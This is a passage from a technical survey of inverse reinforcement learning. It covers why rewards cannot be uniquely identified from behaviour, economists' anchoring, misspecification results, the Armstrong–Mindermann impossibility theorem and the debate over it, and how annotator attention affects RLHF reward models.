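Now suppose γ falls to 0.4 while the rewards stay the same. Under the original reward, L is worth 1 and R is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so L is better. Under the shaped reward, R is worth 4.5 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.3, and R is better.

The error arises because shaping that cancels at a discount of 0.9 does not cancel at 0.4. It leaves a bonus of (0.9 − 0.4) × F(next state) for arriving in a state. For s1 the bonus is 2.5, which is the difference between 0.8 and 3.3. If F(s1) were −5, arriving there would instead bring a penalty of 2.5. F can be any function of the state, so the bonus or penalty can outweigh the real reward, and two rewards that fit the behaviour equally well can rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore find that the worst-case error after a change of discount is the maximum possible, unless the environment is trivial, meaning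 that actions have no effect on the next state.

Because of redistribution, any change in the transition probabilities has the same consequence. If the chance of reaching A falls from 50% to 10%, the reward function that gives 1 in either case still averages 1, but the alternative averages −1.4. A transition that never occurs in the observed environment can have any reward.

These are worst cases, for an algorithm free to return any reward that fits. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the choice. With β = 1, the agent in the example takes R 69% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 45% of the time at γ = 0.4. Write l, r and x for the rewards of L, R and the exit. The two frequencies give

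r + 0.9x − l = 0.8

r + 0.4x − l = −0.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x = 2, and then r − l = −1. Only a constant added to both l and r remains unknown. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved a general result of this kind. As Rawat and Rust summarize it, behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern behaviour in one environment, so they do not conflict with this result. The result covers rewards that depend on the state and the action but not on the next state, and it helps only if the agent has the same reward in both environments.

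Restricting the form of the reward also narrows the choice. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and others with a simulated four-legged ant. After the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a policy trained by ordinary imitation failed completely, but a method that separates the reward from a learned shaping term let the ant develop a crawling gait. The proof that this separation works assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and that transitions are deterministic. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, adds two conditions, one on how the states connect and one on the success of the training, and shows that the ambiguity returns if any of the four fails.

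### The same problem in economics

Economists studied this model as dynamic discrete choice before IRL existed. In a well-known 1987 application by Rust, a manager repeatedly decides whether to replace a bus engine. The economist assumes that the manager always takes the best action, but that each action's payoff includes a random part that only the manager observes. The choices therefore look random to the economist. If the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula, with future values that account for later random parts.

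The maximum-entropy version of IRL assumes instead that the agent values randomness in its own choices. Kang proves that the two models produce the same policy and distribution of data, so no record of states and actions can show whether an agent's choices vary because it has private information or because it values randomness.

Economists usually remove the shaping ambiguity by choosing an anchor action in each state and assuming its reward is known, often zero. This supplies the |S| missing numbers. The remaining rewards can then be computed in three steps.

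1. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their values.
2. The anchor's known reward, its transition probabilities and how often the agent chooses it give an equation for the value of each state, which has exactly one solution.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of each action leaves its reward.

In the bus model the anchor is replacement, because the price of an engine is known. In the example above, one can anchor L and the exit at zero, which gives R a reward of 0.8. A still simpler choice is to use the logarithm of each action's observed probability as its reward. All four rewards below produce the same behaviour at γ = 0.9 and β = 1:

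| Reward function | L | R | Exit | Advantage of R at γ = 0.9 | Advantage of R at γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Shaped with F(s1) = 5 | 1 | 4.5 | −3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| L and exit anchored at zero | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.17 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, which is right about the fit, since an anchored reward can reproduce any Boltzmann policy. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", and the last column supports them, because a wrong anchor gives a wrong forecast once the environment changes. Some anchors are easier to justify, as in a 2026 study by Lee and others, cited by Rawat and Rust, of people who read fiction in paid instalments. A reader can always stop, and stopping plausibly yields nothing and ends the process.

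Some counterfactual questions can be answered without an anchor. Shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the average of F over the starting states. The difference in value between two policies is therefore the same for every reward that fits, as long as the dynamics and the discount don't change. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to estimate such differences with the logarithm of the policy in place of the reward. In the example, forcing the agent to take L instead of R lowers its value by 0.8 under all four rewards. Predictions are also the same under every reward that fits if someone removes an action without affecting the others, or adds a known bonus in the same units, because the shaping terms still cancel.

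Besides the anchor, economists commonly assume a value for the discount factor and assume that agents know the true transition probabilities. Where the reward is known, they can estimate the agents' beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that sets the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and uses the direction of serves to infer what servers believe about their chances.

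### When the assumed rule is wrong

The results so far depend on the agent following the assumed rule. Skalse and Abate also ask how far behaviour can depart from that rule before the inferred reward goes wrong. The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. Under this model, a policy reveals only which actions are best, so an observer who applies it to an agent that follows a different rule may infer the wrong best actions or find no reward that fits.

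An error in the Boltzmann model preserves the ranking of policies only if it is in the temperature. An observer who assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2 infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, so every comparison stays the same. Suppose instead that the error is in the discount. The agent in the example discounts at 0.4, but the observer, who knows the rewards for L and R, assumes 0.9. The agent takes R 45% of the time, and the observer concludes that the exit's reward is 0.89 instead of 2. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

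More demonstrations do not correct a wrongly assumed decision rule. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They scale the error in each direction by the curvature of the fitting objective, much as the Fisher information matrix does, so their measure ignores changes in the weights that do not affect behaviour. The guarantee also holds when the model is misspecified, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting weights, which need not be the true ones.

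Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much assuming the wrong decision rule worsens reward inference. They used simulated humans because inferences about real people can't be checked against their true reward functions, which are unknown. Each simulated human computed the value of actions with one part of the calculation altered. Some planned only a few steps ahead or discounted future rewards too steeply. Others overestimated the chance of good outcomes or their own control over events, weighed losses more than gains, or cared only about the best moment of an experience.

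The main test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. A program used up to 30 steps of the agent's behavior to compute the exact probability of each candidate. Chan and colleagues scored the result by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward function.

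When the program was given the human's bias, irrationality often made the reward easier to infer. Every type of bias except the distorted weighing of gains and losses had at least one setting that allowed better inference than perfect rationality. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged the same way under all four candidate rewards, so the behaviour was almost uninformative (an information gain of 0.004 out of a possible 1.39). A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the preference for speed was strong enough, and the gain rose to 0.696.

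However, when the program assumed a Boltzmann-rational human and the human had another bias, inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior probabilities. The loss from the wrong model was much larger than the differences that the biases themselves caused. For example, in a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom, a human who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the bottom one because the top one is more than four steps away. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality attributes this choice to preference and infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one.

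A roughly correct model was often enough to improve on the Boltzmann assumption. The program did better in many cases when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and also when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. Skalse and Abate reach a seemingly opposite conclusion because they consider the worst case over all reward functions, whereas Chan and colleagues averaged over 64 candidates that are zero in most states, which leaves little room for shaping. The experiment is more encouraging for narrow tasks where an observer can list the plausible goals beforehand. It is weaker evidence about real people, who combine several biases at once, some perhaps still undiscovered.

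### Agents that are still learning

A person exploring film genres makes choices that do not yet reflect settled tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such a learner's actions but not its rewards.

The first assumption is only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. The observer can then identify the best action. With a single state, the observer can simply predict that the learner's last action is the best one, and acting on this prediction gives a total loss at most 1 greater than the learner's. In general, the observer can infer nothing more. A learner that always takes the first action has no regret if only that action gives a reward, but it also has none if all actions give the same reward, which is the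 zero-reward problem again. The observer cannot tell these two cases apart, however long it watches, so the error in the inferred reward does not shrink.

The result is better for a learner that chooses actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to its current estimates, provided these converge to the true values. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and converts the logarithms of the frequencies into rewards. If the learner's accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, the observer's accumulated error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error per step tends to zero. The bound is weaker when the learner takes some actions very rarely.

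The method requires a known β and a normalization that fixes the sum of the rewards. In problems with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of the action values in each state, then recover those values rather than the rewards. Without these fixed sums, one constant per state stays unknown, which is the same freedom as the function F in potential shaping.

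## Inferring goals and irrationality together

Suppose a person eats cake every night. An observer who assumes that people do what they want will conclude that this person loves cake, but the person may be trying to diet and failing through lack of self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analyze an observer who knows neither the person's goals nor their decision rule, called the planner. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so π = p(R). It contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. The observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R.

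At least four pairs produce the cake eating:

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for skipping | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Wants nothing and acts by habit | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever the reward is |
| Hates cake and chooses perfectly badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Wants to diet but lacks self-control | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward, but eats any cake within reach |

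A helper should buy cake for the cake lover and hide it from the dieter.

Watching an agent in several environments narrows the choice of reward when the decision rule is known, but not when the rule must be inferred too. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly in every situation. The observer still cannot determine the reward, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever else the person does. Asking the person only adds more behaviour to explain, since a planner can produce the sentence "I wish I could stop" whether or not it is true.

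### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner maps R to π. A planner that returns π whatever the reward is enough to prove this. Eating cake every night is therefore compatible with loving cake, hating it or caring about something unrelated, such as stamps. Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies in the original environment, but here two rewards compatible with the same behaviour can rank policies in opposite orders.

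To find out how much a helper could lose, Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a paper on agents that observe a distorted version of their true reward. Suppose the helper decides each night for ten nights whether to serve cake, and each night's reward is between 0 and 1. Every reward R has a mirror image, 1 − R. A plan that earns G in total under R earns 10 − G under the mirror image. Let M and m be the most and the least that any plan can earn under R.

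1. Under R, the regret of the plan is M − G.
2. Under the mirror image, the best plan earns 10 − m, so the regret is (10 − m) − (10 − G) = G − m.
3. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

If R is 1 for each night with cake and 0 for each night without, M − m is 10 over ten nights. Serving cake every night gives a regret of 0 if the person loves it and 10 if the person hates it. Serving it on five nights gives a regret of 5 either way, and no plan can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal" in their introduction, but their theorem guarantees only half of the maximum.

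### Why simplicity does not help

Impossibility results of this kind usually depend on treating all hypotheses alike. The standard remedy is Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A million nines have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas a million random digits need a program about as long as the list. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

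Three "degenerate" pairs turn out to be almost as short as any pair can be:

- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. This is the person who eats by habit.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. On a single evening this is a love of cake. Over a whole life it is a love of doing exactly what one does, including missing trains.
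- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the previous one. This person fails at everything, and someone who looks both ways before crossing the road must want to be run over.

The proof compares the degenerate pairs with the shortest pair that produces π. Adding a short instruction to run that pair's planner on its reward gives a program for π. A few more lines turn that program into any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner, for example, ignores its input and runs π. If the shortest pair took a million bits and the conversions added at most 100 bits in total, each degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,100 bits.

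This argument needs a condition on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the conversions add at most c bits, for some intuitively low c. In ordinary languages, picking the action with the highest reward takes a short loop. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so the choice of c is a matter of judgement.

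The same condition applies to the person's real goals. Suppose the dieter also goes to the gym every morning. On the intended reading, the person wants to be healthy, so going to the gym serves that goal and eating cake is a lapse. If we reverse the reward, and also reverse the planner so that it treats each reward as its negative, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. But on this reading the person wants to be unhealthy, so eating cake serves the goal and going to the gym is the lapse. In general, (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and their complexities differ by at most c bits.

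A difference of c bits can matter. Under a prior that halves with each additional bit, a 20-bit difference gives odds of about a million to one. The proofs limit the advantage that simplicity can give the correct pair, but they do not show that the prior makes a wrong pair more probable.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as π. Requiring a simple reward does not exclude it either, and requiring a simple planner admits the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it probably still admits mixtures, such as a person who eats cake out of habit on weekdays and because they love it at weekends.

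### The disputed step

To conclude that Occam's razor picks a wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the intended pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, to be longer than the degenerate ones. They label this claim Conjecture 9 and support it with three mostly qualitative arguments.

Human biases are intricate. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to specify such effects in every situation. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions, so the intended pair must contain choices that π does not determine. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to derive goals from behaviour.

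Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, replied that the intended pair might itself be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The shortest program for the cake eater's policy might be "run this weak-willed planner on a wish to diet". The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program plus a little more. The intended pair's intricacy does not make it longer than the alternatives, because the behaviour is intricate too. Its extra information does not make it longer either, because every program that generates a policy contains information that the policy alone does not.

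Kokotajlo also argued that the same reasoning would apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions. One degenerate alternative has no initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that will happen. Another puts the whole history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are nearly as short as the shortest explanation, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of physics.

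Armstrong answered that the intended pair determines both the person's behaviour and how far the person falls short of the best action in every situation. For the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is trivial, because it is either zero everywhere or the same at every step. Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two complex images must be larger than a file that unpacks into only one of them, unless the second image can be derived from the first. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the conclusion, because if the shortest program for the behaviour already consists of the biases and the goal, including the shortfall adds nothing to its length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but took the failure to find any simple derivation as evidence against it.

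Kokotajlo's main objection is sound, but it affects only Conjecture 9. The three arguments show that the intended pair is complicated, but they don't show that it is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. The conjecture may still be true, and even Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient. The simplest account of a brain may not divide into a planner and a reward.

The comparison with physics doesn't refute the theorems, which would hold for physics too. Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to predicting π, and that every compatible pair predicts π equally well. Physicists do need to separate laws from starting conditions when they ask what would have happened if things had been different. But they can apply the same laws to many starting conditions, whereas nobody can give a person new goals and watch the same planner pursue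 them.

Neither objection rules out the reversed pair. Even if the intended pair were the shortest, its negation would be at most c bits longer. The choice between a person's goals and their exact opposite would then depend on a few bits, which depend on the programming language.

### Learning biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a program must assume to learn the planner. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. Some demonstrators gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones, some saw only nearby rewards, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 also chose with Boltzmann noise.

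A neural network took a grid and a reward function as input and returned a policy. Shah and colleagues could train the network to match a demonstrator's behaviour, adjust the rewards until the network reproduced that behaviour, or do both at once. All versions assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar grids, and a penalty on large network weights favoured simpler planners. The score was the true reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred one:

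| Further assumption | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The rewards are known in 7,000 of 8,000 grids | 89.5% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| None | 2.6% |

For the "close to optimal" version, Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. A version without that initial training inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted behaviour better. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the "close to optimal" version. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this failure, because a model can predict behaviour accurately without inferring the right goals.

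The network that learned the biases planned only approximately, which hurt its performance. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed an optimal demonstrator, and they conclude that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their detailed results support this only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner beat the "close to optimal" network on all six of those, but lost on all six noisy ones and scored below 9% on two of them. Its overall average was 71.9%.

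The assumptions also have limits outside the simulation. An observer who sees only someone eating cake and assumes near-optimal behaviour will infer that the person loves cake. A failed diet becomes the better explanation only when other behaviour, such as going to the gym, is hard to explain without the wish to diet. Knowing the rewards in some tasks helps if the same weakness appears in others, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

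### Votes on language-model answers

The same ambiguity affects the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these votes, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that A beats B to

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

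This is the Boltzmann formula for two actions with β = 1, so the logarithm of the odds in favour of A equals the difference in scores. A vote of 73% to 27% therefore indicates a difference of about 1, and an even vote indicates no difference.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the difference in scores with

log odds = η + β·Δ

where Δ is the difference in quality that a fully attentive annotator would see, β is the attention given to that comparison, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. Suppose η is zero. A small difference of 0.2 with full attention (β = 1) gives a vote of 55% to 45%, and so does a large difference of 2 with β = 0.1. The near-even vote may mean that the answers are about equally good or that one has a serious flaw that most annotators missed.

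More votes give a more precise estimate of the product β·Δ but cannot separate β from Δ, so the Fisher information matrix for the two parameters has a zero eigenvalue. If η is also unknown, any set of quality scores fits any votes, because the defaults can be chosen to compensate. This closely parallels Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, with attention and defaults corresponding to the planner.

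Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking when every majority is right. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. With attention scaled to give moderate votes, the figures are:

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Vote for the better answer | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.06 |
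| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.33 |

If each answer had a single score, the log odds for A over B and B over C would add up to the log odds for A over C. Here they add up to 0.6, but the log odds for A over C are 0.1. The Bradley–Terry model therefore can't fit all three comparisons exactly, and its fit ranks B above A because B's advantage over C was easy to notice.

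Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. With ties and rarely compared pairs removed, the data covered 32 models and 15,001 votes. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would give about 2.5%, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

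The votes therefore do not come from a single score per model, although the misfit is small. The misfit is weaker evidence about attention, because the votes combine many prompts and annotators, and combining people with different tastes can produce the same inconsistency. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakens the result, to a p-value of 0.06.

Records of how people decide, such as response times, can supply information that their choices lack. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, while response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the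 bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

Gaze was also informative. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at a bar they have already decided to choose. Both measurements come from a task in which the difference was always visible, so they do not show how long annotators take to judge an answer when they miss its flaw. Those annotators might well decide quickly.

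### Where normative assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption. People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Extracting these assumptions from people's judgements of one another is not straightforward, because those judgements are also behaviour that an observer has to interpret.

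Some candidate assumptions concern the planner. Assuming that people choose near-optimally rules out a person who hates cake and always makes the worst choice by their own preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that people are inattentive only to the extent that attention is costly. Behaviour in several environments then yields a set of possible goals and attention costs, not a single answer. Other candidates fix part of the reward. In the tennis study described by Rawat and Rust, assuming that players want to win makes it possible to infer their beliefs.

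An observer could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker against Bob. Under one algorithm, she estimates from the cards that she will win, and calls because she wants the money. Under another, she estimates from Bob's confidence that she will lose, and calls to flatter him. The action is the same, but the algorithms suggest different goals, provided that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance. For a human brain, someone would have to establish what the corresponding signals mean.

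For RLHF, the assumption concerns whose judgement counts. Xing's true quality is the evaluation the developer wants annotators to make after considering everything relevant, so it already gives careful judgement priority over quick reactions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement, providing independent evidence about facts, and exercising authority. Overlooking a flaw is plainly an error if the votes are evidence, but if annotators have authority over the outcome, it is less clear that anyone may correct their votes.

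Language models are another possible source of normative assumptions. Stuart Russell had questioned the theorem's practical importance by citing Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell argued that it would be absurd to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong (2023), in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, agreed about Kasparov but recalled trying to lose to a young daughter at chess and sometimes failing.

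Armstrong then described a weak queen move to GPT-3, an early language model, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. It answered yes when the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000, but when the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her. Armstrong attributes this to the many normative assumptions in human writing, which a model absorbs in training. The method still depends on words such as "flourishing" meaning the same to the model as to people, even in situations nobody has described yet.

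A reader who repeated the test got the same results from a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, but varied and unhelpful answers from the original version. If this informal comparison is typical, the usable assumptions come partly from annotators' votes, which could themselves reflect either what annotators value or what they failed to notice.
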